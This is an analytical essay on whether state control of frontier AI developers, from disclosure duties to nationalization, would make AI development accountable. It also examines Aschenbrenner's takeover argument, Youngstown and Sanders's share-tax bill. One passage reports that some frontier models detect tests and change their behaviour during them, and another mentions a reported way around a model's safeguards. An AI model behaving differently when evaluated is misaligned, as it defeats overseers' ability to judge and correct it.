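# Government control of AI companies and the accountability of AI development

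## What accountability is, and what government control of AI can mean

Government control of an AI company is a state's power to make decisions that would otherwise belong to the company's managers and owners. It can range from a right to see test results to ownership of the whole firm. In 2026, people who agree on little else called for more of it: analysts who think the survival of nations may depend on AI, critics of the technology industry who want the public to own it, and the heads of AI companies. Whether such control would make AI development more accountable to the public depends on what one means by accountability and which decisions the state takes over.

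The companies in question are frontier developers, which train frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that would match people across most intellectual work, though there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the leading frontier developers in the United States, and none of them is owned by the state. China's leading developers are also private or partly private, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), though they work under much closer official supervision.

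### Accountability as a relation

Politicians often use the word "accountability" but seldom define it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens 2010) cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, about 50 to 70 bills had the word in their titles, and most hardly used it again. The paper separates two senses of the word. As a virtue, accountability is a term of praise for officials who are fair, open and responsive, and people may disagree endlessly about what that requires. As a mechanism, it is a relation between two parties, and one can check whether that relation exists.

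Bovens defined the mechanism of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The process has three stages: information, debate and judgment. The possibility of consequences is essential to judgment, because without it the actor is only providing information. Consequences can be a forced resignation or a ruined reputation as well as a legal penalty, and a body other than the forum can impose them. An audit office, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but it can report to a parliament that can.

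Neither transparency nor consultation is enough to meet this definition, though both are sometimes treated as accountability. A developer that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision but does not make the decision-maker answer for it afterwards.

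Control is the harder case, and the more important one for AI. A state can direct a company through orders, subsidies or laws without anyone having to explain anything. As Bovens writes, "not all forms of control are accountability mechanisms." If a government dictates a developer's every move, the developer may well have to account to the government for how it follows instructions. But the officials who give those instructions may or may not have to account for them to a court, a legislature or the voters. State control of a developer is therefore not enough to show that the public can hold it to account.

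Bovens's own questions about any such relation are who gives the account, to whom, about what, and why the actor feels bound to give it. Taken together with the three stages, they yield five questions that one can put to any frontier developer, whoever owns it:

1. Who answers?
2. To whom?
3. For what?
4. On what information?
5. With what consequences?

In any large organisation, it is hard to determine who should answer for a decision, because many people shape it and may since have left their posts. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or its head, or each official for his or her own part, but each choice lets someone escape responsibility. Government involvement in a company adds to the problem because more people take part in decisions. The Cairo Review concluded that when US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable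 5 model in 2026, cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House had improvised the decision between them.

Bovens lists five kinds of forum to which public bodies answer: political ones such as legislatures and voters, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or clients. In a parliamentary system, civil servants answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters. If any link in this chain breaks, everyone beyond it loses the means to hold the civil servants to account. A private company also answers to shareholders, and Anthropic gained many of them when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Each forum judges by its own standards, and shareholders may punish a delay that a safety inspector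 would applaud. A change of owner can therefore leave a developer answering just as strictly as before, but to different people and for different things.

The scope of the account matters for the same reason. A court may have the power to review whether a contract was lawful but not whether the model was safe to train. A thorough audit of spending can still leave out surveillance entirely.

Reliable information is especially hard to get about AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's three conditions to six existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI as strong, because reviewers see evidence before a device reaches the market, advisory committees and Congress provide the debate, and the agency can order recalls. But Rost rates the arrangement for software that advises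 judges on sentencing as strained, largely because the software's makers can plead trade secrecy. Forced disclosure would fix much of that, but it would not be enough for frontier models. Some of these can detect a test and change their behaviour during it, so a forum with full access to the weights and training records might still misjudge them. The ratings are the judgments of a single analyst who also devised the framework, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. The testing problem does not depend on the ratings, however, and a ministry that owned a developer would face it just as a regulator does.

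Consequences depend a good deal on why the actor came forward. Bovens allows that an obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. An actor that answers questions voluntarily can also stop answering them. The leading American developers took on roughly this kind of obligation in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord to police themselves, and no new law had followed by the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

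### Responsibility without accountability

Being responsible for something means having a duty, while being accountable for it means answering to somebody for how one carries out that duty. Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch has a word for each, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, and their similar origins show why people confuse them. Richard Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, complains that writers in English have stretched "accountability" beyond its core sense of being called to account by somebody else, so that it also covers an official's inner standards. A developer whose staff worry sincerely about safety has a sense of responsibility, which may be worth a great deal, but this does not make the developer accountable to anyone.

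A body can have a duty without being accountable for it. A government ministry has as much of a duty as a factory to keep poison out of a river. Yet when Bovens surveyed the matter in 2007, prosecutors in Britain, France and the Netherlands could bring local public bodies before the criminal courts but not the organs of the central state. Only Norway, Denmark and Ireland exposed both to prosecution. A British ministry therefore had responsibility without accountability to the criminal courts, though it was still accountable to Parliament, which could question the minister.

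The most common argument for government control is that national survival is the state's responsibility. That may be true, but it doesn't establish who could hold the state accountable for how it used a frontier developer to fulfil that responsibility.

### Degrees of control

Nationalization, strictly speaking, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. In 2024 the researchers Cheng and Katzke argued that people should instead watch for what they called soft nationalization, in which the government combines narrower powers, such as inspections, licences, board seats and limits on customers, and adds to them as events seem to require. They predicted this process, without recommending it, because they expected the American government to want more power over frontier developers as their models came to matter for national security. Buying or seizing firms of that size, they argued,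 would be expensive, would end up in the courts and might weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead, whereas narrower powers could give the government most of what it wanted.

One weakness of the term is that reporting duties and government contracts are ordinary in many industries, and few people would say that an airline or a drug company is halfway to nationalization because it has to file safety data. It is also unclear whether the legal and financial obstacles would hold if a government came to believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was close. But the underlying observation seems right that a state can own much of a company with little control over it, or control much of it with little ownership.

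It helps, then, to ask which decisions pass from the company to the government at each of six degrees of control: disclosure duties, compulsory contracts, release authority, equity stakes, operating control and full ownership. They are listed roughly by how close they come to ownership. The government's power does not rise evenly from one to the next, and a government may use several at once.

A disclosure duty gives the state very little control over a company. The company must share certain facts with the state, but still decides what to train, when to release it and whom to serve. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The June 2026 executive order is weaker in form, since it sets up only a voluntary 30-day channel through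 which the government can examine models before release. The difference may be smaller in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access anyway.

Under a compulsory contract, the company can no longer decide whether to supply the government, or how soon. Because computing capacity is limited, an order that puts the state first also partly determines who has to wait. The company still controls its research programme, its other products and its prices for everyone else. The terms of use are contested, and were the subject of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A contract that obliges the company to deliver a model is much milder if it lets the company forbid certain uses.

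Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. Where the state has this power, a company may still choose what to build, whom to hire and how to spend its money, but it needs permission to release a model. This is largely a power to stop releases. It does not let officials make a company build a model it does not want to build, or build one well.

Power over release also leaves a gap, because a company barred from selling a model can still use it internally, including to help make the next one. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News. Ya Libnan reports that he also suggested giving the government authority to block training, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successor. Power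 over training reaches much further into a company than power over release, so proposals that mention both need to be read carefully.

An equity stake gives the state only the rights its shares carry. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim, 2026) mentions two proposals with very different rights. Publicly held non-voting shares would pass profits on to citizens but give the state no say in decisions. A golden share, which is a special share with a veto, would let the government block a company's action when public safety was under threat, and might amount to release authority. An ordinary minority holding falls between the two, because the state votes alongside other investors but managers still run the company. The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has shown interest in stakes in AI developers. A state with a tenth of the shares and no veto would have less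 control over a developer than a regulator that had release authority but owned no shares.

Under operating control, the state decides what the developer trains, how it divides staff and computing power, and who runs it. The shareholders keep their shares and a claim on any profits, and the company keeps its name and control of any routine business the government chooses not to direct. The United States came close to this in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

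Full ownership also transfers the profits and losses, the intellectual property, and legal title to the weights. The company then has no right to make any decision, though it may still make some in practice because an owner can delegate. A state corporation with its own board, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American public power company that Kim takes as a model, can have more day-to-day freedom from ministers than a private firm under operating control. Either arrangement counts as a takeover if the state has acquired the power to make the developer's main decisions, and a frontier developer in that position is a government developer, regardless of who holds the shares.

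The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over some training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified development work and computing capacity that the government directs. Hard nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures fell short or in a crisis. Escalation could speed up if a model crossed a recognised danger threshold, officials learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on the models, or China made a breakthrough. By the same account, China has less need to seize private developers because the state can already steer them through party channels, registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

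This is one analyst's reading, and it gives more attention to the pressures toward control than to anything that might reverse them. It suggested that control would grow less through legislation than through improvised responses to particular crises, and Congress had indeed passed no new law by the end of November. It is also right that the dispute is about who has the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Most current proposals concern that authority, which a government could acquire without buying shares in AI companies.

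The people who make or resist these proposals fall into three broad camps. Advocates of takeover for survival hold that because the state has a duty to protect the nation, it must make the main decisions about any technology on which survival depends. Advocates of public ownership for democratic control, among them the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, hold that something with so much power over people's jobs and freedom should not belong to a few very rich men. The third camp would keep developers private and put them under outside rules, though its members differ widely on how strict those rules should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants binding federal legislation, while Adam Thierer opposes state direction in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*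 (2026).

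## The case for takeover from the state's duty to ensure survival

Advocates of takeover for survival begin with a duty that most people already think the state has. In steps, their argument is:

1. A state's first duty is to make sure that its people survive.
2. Frontier AI could decide whether they do.
3. The state cannot rely on private companies to protect its people from that danger.
4. Lesser controls, such as inspections or a veto on releases, would not be enough.
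5. The state is therefore justified in taking over the frontier developers.

The conclusion depends on all four claims above. Someone who believes AI will settle the fate of nations can still oppose a takeover if they think inspections and a veto would deal with the danger.

### From Hamilton to supreme emergency

The argument is older than AI. Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 23* (1787), urged Americans to adopt a constitution that would let the national government raise armies, build fleets and collect the money to support them. He wrote that these powers "ought to exist without limitation" because nobody can foresee every danger a nation will face or everything it will need in response. He argued that whoever has the job of defending the country should have the means to do it, and that anyone who wants to limit those means must first show that the possible dangers have known limits.

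Hamilton was writing about whether the nation or the separate states should control soldiers, ships and taxes. He did not discuss whether the government should run private industries. His principle could extend to any industry on which the armed forces depend, but those industries now include steel, fuel, shipping, telephones and many others, and almost nobody thinks the government should take over all of them. Advocates of takeover therefore have to explain why AI is different from these industries.

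One possible explanation is that AI could create an emergency so extreme that the ordinary rules no longer hold. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may even attack first if waiting would put its territory or independence at serious risk. He went further for what he called a supreme emergency, and his main example was Britain between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942, when bombing German cities seemed its only way to strike at Hitler. Deliberately killing civilians is among the gravest breaches of the rules of war, but Walzer thought, with some hesitation, that Britain was justified in doing so during those two years. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, takes from Walzer's account the conditions that the danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. In Walzer's view, leaders who break the rules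 in such a case are still guilty, because the rules remain in force.

Taking over a company is a far smaller wrong than bombing a city. Governments take private property, with compensation, for roads and reservoirs, so an advocate of takeover does not need a supreme emergency to justify a lawful purchase. The supreme emergency doctrine matters more when a government wants to skip compensation or a legislative vote because it says there is no time.

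Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, objects to Walzer's doctrine on the grounds that leaders always have morally better alternatives, which are often better strategy too. Sandin points to the one limit Walzer leaves in place, that the emergency action must not cause an even worse disaster. Leaders are poorly placed to judge this in the confusion of an emergency. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could use the doctrine too. If they can, an argument that justifies an American takeover also justifies a Chinese one, and each takeover gives the other government a reason for its own. Similarly, the Cairo Review predicts that the more American developers look like part of a national security project, the more pressure both governments will feel to pull their developers closer.

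Britain's conduct also shows that emergency measures can outlast the emergency. Walzer thought the emergency had passed by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war. Britain went on bombing cities until the spring of 1945, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the middle of 1942. A government that took over AI developers in a crisis might find it just as hard to give up control afterward.

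### Who favours a takeover and who only predicts one

The best-known recent version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In one of the essays, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might keep their owners. Aschenbrenner compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud providers. But he also wanted one official chain of command over superintelligence, so his project would be a takeover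 even if the companies' ownership didn't change.

He gave four main reasons for it. Private companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies without invasive vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only the state can provide. No chief executive should have sole command of a weapon this powerful, since they might be able to use it to overthrow the government. Safety decisions would come too fast, and rest on evidence too unclear, for ordinary regulation. And only a government could build an alliance of democracies and stop hostile states from developing superintelligence.

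Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was a prediction, but he also called the project the only sane option, so he both expects a takeover and favours one. The distinction matters because people often cite predictions of government control as if they were arguments for it.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A programme of that size need not involve a takeover, however, since the government could pay private companies to do the work and leave their managers in charge.

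Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory, Futurism reported. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want the government to nationalize the companies, at least for now. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned that nationalization would follow if Silicon Valley took away everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to work with the military. His warning was a prediction of how politicians would react, and it does not establish that they would be right.

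A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review, which interprets the phrase as early contingency planning. Even if Congress passed the bill, that phrase alone would not give anyone the power to seize a company.

### Survival and the nuclear analogy

Few people dispute that a state should protect its people. Walzer makes an exception for a government that rules violently against the will of its own people, and says such a government may lose its right to defend itself even against an invasion. The duty to protect people also doesn't determine how a state should do it. For example, states must protect people from epidemics, but many leave vaccine production to private companies.

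It is harder to know whether AI could decide a nation's survival. Justifying a takeover takes a more definite danger than one that nobody can rule out, and Walzer's test for striking first gives some idea of how definite. He required an obvious intention to do harm, active preparation for it, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. A rival state building large computing clusters may be preparing to dominate its neighbours or simply to sell software, and the preparations may look much the same either way.

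There is good evidence that some frontier models matter to national security. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was better than humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In June 2026 there were reports that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that holds back a model as too dangerous for ordinary release has conceded the central premise behind state control. That seems right for control over releases, but a country can survive a great many break-ins to its networks. The claim that the state's survival is at stake rests on forecasts about systems that nobody has built, such as Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s.

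Aschenbrenner supports the larger claim by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons, which no country would let a startup own. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison. He has a commercial interest in doing so, because Nvidia profits from selling chips widely, but there are good reasons to doubt the comparison. People use the same AI models to write software, answer letters and study for exams, while a nuclear weapon has no use except as a weapon. A bomb also needs rare material that inspectors can count and guard, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The first atomic bombs came out of a government programme, so the government had no thriving industry to take over.

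Aschenbrenner pointed out that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The American government kept the weapons for itself, while private companies built nuclear power stations. Boeing made long-range bombers for the military and then applied what it had learned to the 707 airliner. He expected AI to follow the same course once the most dangerous period was over.

Comparing AI to aircraft answers the objection that AI has many peaceful uses, but it makes those uses sound too easy to separate from the military ones. An airliner and a bomber are different machines, but Fable 5 was a public version of the Mythos 5 model. Anthropic said that officials restricted access to Fable 5 because they believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards. If one model serves both markets, a government that wants to reserve the dangerous uses for itself must also control the civilian product. This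 strengthens the government's reason for control, but it also makes control more burdensome for everyone who uses the product.

The nuclear comparison does not by itself support a takeover, either. Private companies in the United States help make parts for nuclear weapons, though they are not allowed to possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner admits that, by that standard, his own proposal would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands.

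### Whether the state can rely on private companies

One argument for takeover is that AI companies are vulnerable to foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but the general worry is well founded. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

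Aschenbrenner also argues that competition could push all the developers to rush, even those that take safety seriously. He says the developers have shown neither the competence nor the seriousness that their own warnings require, and that their special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The last point apparently refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

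The best reason not to rely on AI companies alone is probably that a company that causes a catastrophe cannot lose more than it is worth, while the public may lose far more. Companies do have reasons to be careful. Their model weights are among the most valuable things they own, and Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos. But because a company's own losses are limited, even a well-run one with sincere executives will tend to spend less on preventing disasters than the public would want.

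The companies' weaknesses support a takeover only if the state would do better, and Aschenbrenner was not confident that it would. He recalled that the American atomic programme began very badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and for months in 1941 American officials ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, warns that a careless or insecure government project could damage national security more than the present arrangement. A single project might be easier to guard than several companies, but a spy who got into it would find everything in one place.

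### The least intrusive measure

A government that has to act may not have to take over. Walzer held that measures short of war are better than war whenever they offer hope of similar or nearly similar results, and the same test suits a choice between regulating AI companies and taking them over. He also thought that nobody could say in advance how long to try the milder measures. In 1967 Israel had little time for diplomacy because it could not keep its reservists in uniform for long, while Egypt could leave its regular army on the border indefinitely. A government that wants to skip milder controls on AI should likewise be able to explain why waiting is dangerous.

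The table applies this test to four threats that could lead a government to consider a takeover.

| Threat | Least intrusive measure that might work | When it might fail | What a takeover would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign spies steal the weights | Compulsory security standards, with inspections and help from the intelligence services | The company lacks the skill to meet the standards, or cheats | Direct command of staff and buildings |
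| A developer refuses military use | A contract with another developer or, failing that, a compulsory contract | No other model is good enough, and the company's staff will not cooperate | Power to replace the managers, but not to make researchers stay |
| Developers race and neglect safety | One binding rule for all of them, with official power to delay training | Officials decide too slowly, or foreign developers carry on | An end to competition at home, but not abroad |
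| Developers lose control of their AI | Official power to stop training, and an agreement between states to stop together | Tests give no reliable warning, or other states refuse | Faster orders to stop, but no solution to the technical problem |

The risk that model weights will be stolen is the strongest argument for deep government involvement, and Aschenbrenner thinks this risk alone requires a government project. But RAND found that companies may need the government's help, which is less than a takeover. Defence contractors already guard military secrets under government rules while remaining privately owned. The Cairo Review expects AI developers to end up in a similar position, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. Under such rules, officials would decide who may enter the building and which computers may hold the weights, without needing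 to decide what the developer trains or who runs it.

A company's refusal to allow military use of its models is a much weaker reason for takeover. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it would be hard to show that the nation's survival depended on either. The government could also turn to other suppliers, since OpenAI was expanding its work for the state at the time. The case would be stronger if one company's model were far ahead of the others and the armed forces depended on it, but even then a compulsory contract might be enough.

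On racing between developers, Aschenbrenner objects that regulators spend years on standards, while the hardest decisions about superintelligence would come week by week. Ordinary rule-making does have this weakness, but it would matter less if an official had standing authority to halt a training run at short notice, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. The official would need expert staff inside each company but would not have to run the companies.

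A takeover does least to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rates a US national project as high risk for loss of control, war and "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship, and as low risk only for misuse by people such as terrorists. It rates light regulation of private companies as high risk for loss of control and misuse, and as moderate risk for war and lock-in. A national project would therefore keep dangerous models away from terrorists but make the rivalry between states more dangerous.

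These ratings are judgments by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development. The halt has the lowest ratings of the four overall. Even a reader who distrusts the ratings can accept that changing who gives the orders does not make an AI system easier to control.

A takeover could also weaken the country it was meant to protect. The Cairo Review notes that every increase in Washington's power over releases makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access. It also warns that a nationalized Chinese developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind. There is no obvious reason why an American developer would avoid the same problem.

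### Youngstown and the power to seize

An American president might decide that milder measures had failed and order officials to take charge of a developer. President Harry Truman did this to the steel industry in 1952, during the Korean War. After months of failed talks over pay and conditions, the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman argued from national survival in the order, which appears in FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He wrote that almost all weapons needed steel, that the atomic energy programme needed it too, and that a stoppage would put soldiers in greater danger.

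Truman took operating control of the steel mills but left their ownership unchanged. Shareholders could still receive dividends and managers kept their posts, but the managers now had to run the mills for the United States under Sawyer's directions. Operating control is also the most likely form for an emergency seizure of an AI developer.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Government lawyers claimed that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes did let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had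 also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow emergency seizures in labour disputes. Truman could not rely on his position as commander in chief either. Taking private property to keep production going, Black wrote, was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

Black accepted that Congress could authorize such a seizure. So even if Hamilton was right that the federal government needs unlimited powers of defence, the president cannot exercise all of them alone.

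Another opinion in the case has had more influence than Black's. The Robert H. Jackson Center, in *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*, describes Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion as the Court's most enduring framework for judging presidential power. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, drew on his own experience as a president's legal adviser, which had taught him that broad and undefined powers were both useful and very dangerous. He divided presidential actions into three categories, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises:

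- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain.
- **The action goes against the express or implied will of Congress.** The president's power is at its weakest. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

A president who seized an AI developer without new legislation would start from a weak legal position. Government lawyers would probably argue that Congress had been silent about AI, so the seizure fell in the "zone of twilight", and that the danger left no time to ask Congress for authority. The company's lawyers would answer that Congress had given the president narrower powers over industry and had deliberately withheld the power of seizure.

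The president might do better to rely on the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and compel companies to accept contracts. A president could use it to direct so much computing capacity to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without further approval from Congress or the courts. Congress could settle much of the doubt. If it voted down a power to nationalize developers, a later president who seized one anyway would be in much the same position as Truman.

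Youngstown might still be of limited help to an AI company. The government held the mills for about eight weeks, because an appeals court suspended the first ruling against the seizure on the day the judge issued it. A steel mill changes little in eight weeks, but in that time officials could copy an AI developer's weights and study its methods, and they would keep what they had learned even if a court returned the company to its owners. It is also possible that no developer would sue. The steel companies sued because Truman had acted against their wishes, but developers that had agreed to merge into a government project, as Aschenbrenner expected, would have little reason to.

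### Who checks the controller

Even if all its premises are true, the survival argument shows only that the state should make the main decisions about frontier AI. It does not establish who could question officials about those decisions and impose consequences for bad ones.

Aschenbrenner answers that a democratic state already has the necessary checks. He argues that constitutions, courts, and customs such as generals refusing illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while nothing comparable restrains a company's chief executive. He is right that these checks are older and better tested than any company's board. But they work only when the people who apply them know what is happening, and he himself notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. His suggestion that the Senate confirm an AI project's senior officials would be an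 improvement, though senators would be voting before the officials had done anything. He also concedes that almost no one has worked out how the checks and balances on such a project would operate.

The dangers that might justify a takeover also give officials reasons to act quickly and in secret. Speed and secrecy make it harder for a court or legislature to find out what officials have done and judge it. Even Hamilton, who wanted no limits on the powers of defence, told his readers to examine a government's structure carefully before giving it such powers, and to reject any plan of government that could not be trusted with them.

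## The case for public ownership as democratic control

Advocates of public ownership object more to who makes AI companies' decisions than to the decisions themselves. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (New York Times, June 1, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a handful of billionaires might determine the future of humanity "with virtually no democratic input". Voters can remove a president or a senator but not the chief executive of OpenAI, even though his decisions may affect their jobs, privacy and perhaps safety.

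### Legitimacy without a foreign rival

The argument is about legitimacy, the right to use power over other people, rather than skill in using it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) collects the usual justifications for democracy and applies them to AI. They are that public debate and self-government make the use of power legitimate, that equal votes reflect people's equal moral worth and prevent domination, and that many people together can know more than a few. The main complaint against AI companies is domination. Even a company that treats people well dominates them if it could stop at any time and they would have no say.

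This argument would hold even without a foreign rival. If China gave up on AI, the case for a takeover on grounds of survival would be much weaker, but a small group of Americans would still be making decisions for everyone else. The two arguments also differ over secrecy, because a government trying to outpace an enemy has reasons to hide its work, while officials who claim a democratic mandate need voters to know what they are doing.

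Ackerman gives a good but exaggerated example of the complaint. Anthropic has promoted a draft bill under which regulators would block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman unfairly presents this as the company's opinion that a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. A threshold for blocking a release is not permission to cause smaller disasters, for which the company could presumably still face lawsuits. But he has a point about who is proposing the number, because how much risk strangers should bear is a political question that Anthropic has no special right to answer. Congress would still have to pass the bill, however, so elected representatives would make the final decision.

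The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a narrower argument in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles called a constitution. Abiri accepts that writing the principles down makes them easier to examine, but he argues that a company cannot give them the authority that comes from public authorship. He proposes that ordinary citizens deliberate over the principles and that special courts develop case law on how to apply them. A developer could then stay privately owned while training its models on principles the public had written.

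Stated broadly, the democratic principle would also justify public ownership of carmakers, banks and newspapers, since they too make decisions that affect people who never chose them. Few democracies want to own them all. Advocates can reply that AI is unusually hard to escape, since someone who refuses to use a chatbot may still lose a job to one. But nobody can opt out of car exhaust either, and governments deal with that by setting limits, written by people whom voters can remove. Advocates therefore need a further reason to prefer ownership to regulation. The most plausible one is that directors take part in decisions before they are final, while regulators often hear of them afterwards. Regulators can also forbid a harmful product more easily than they can get a company to build a useful one.

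Sanders offers a reason based on debt rather than power. Developers trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission, and he concludes that the public should share in the wealth. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), that "influence does not create ownership", since everyone makes use of past inventions. Even if Sanders is right about the debt, it is a better reason to pay people than to give them a vote. A novelist whose work a developer copied may deserve compensation, but would not normally get a say in the developer's safety policy. Developers would also owe the debt to writers in Lagos and Seoul, who would receive nothing from an American fund. The argument from legitimacy has a similar problem, because an American public owner would answer only to American voters for decisions that affect people everywhere.

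### What the main proposals would give the public

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the Senate on June 18. It would make AI companies pay a tax in new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, halving each existing owner's portion. The government would receive half of every class of share, including any class with extra votes. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company such as Google would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

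Seven commissioners would manage the shares and cast all the votes. The president would choose them, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. Directors ordinarily have to serve the company and its shareholders, but these directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

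Voters would have less control over the commission than Sanders's op-ed suggests. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This would help protect the commission from a president who wanted to use AI companies against his opponents, but voters who disliked its decisions could not quickly remove the commissioners. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and an annual report on its work in the boardrooms. But the report could leave out confidential company information, which probably includes most of what anyone would want to know about an unreleased model.

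Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and Sanders had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) spoke to him. The bill would also face a court challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the transfer would violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, so judges would have to decide whether a demand for half of a company is a tax.

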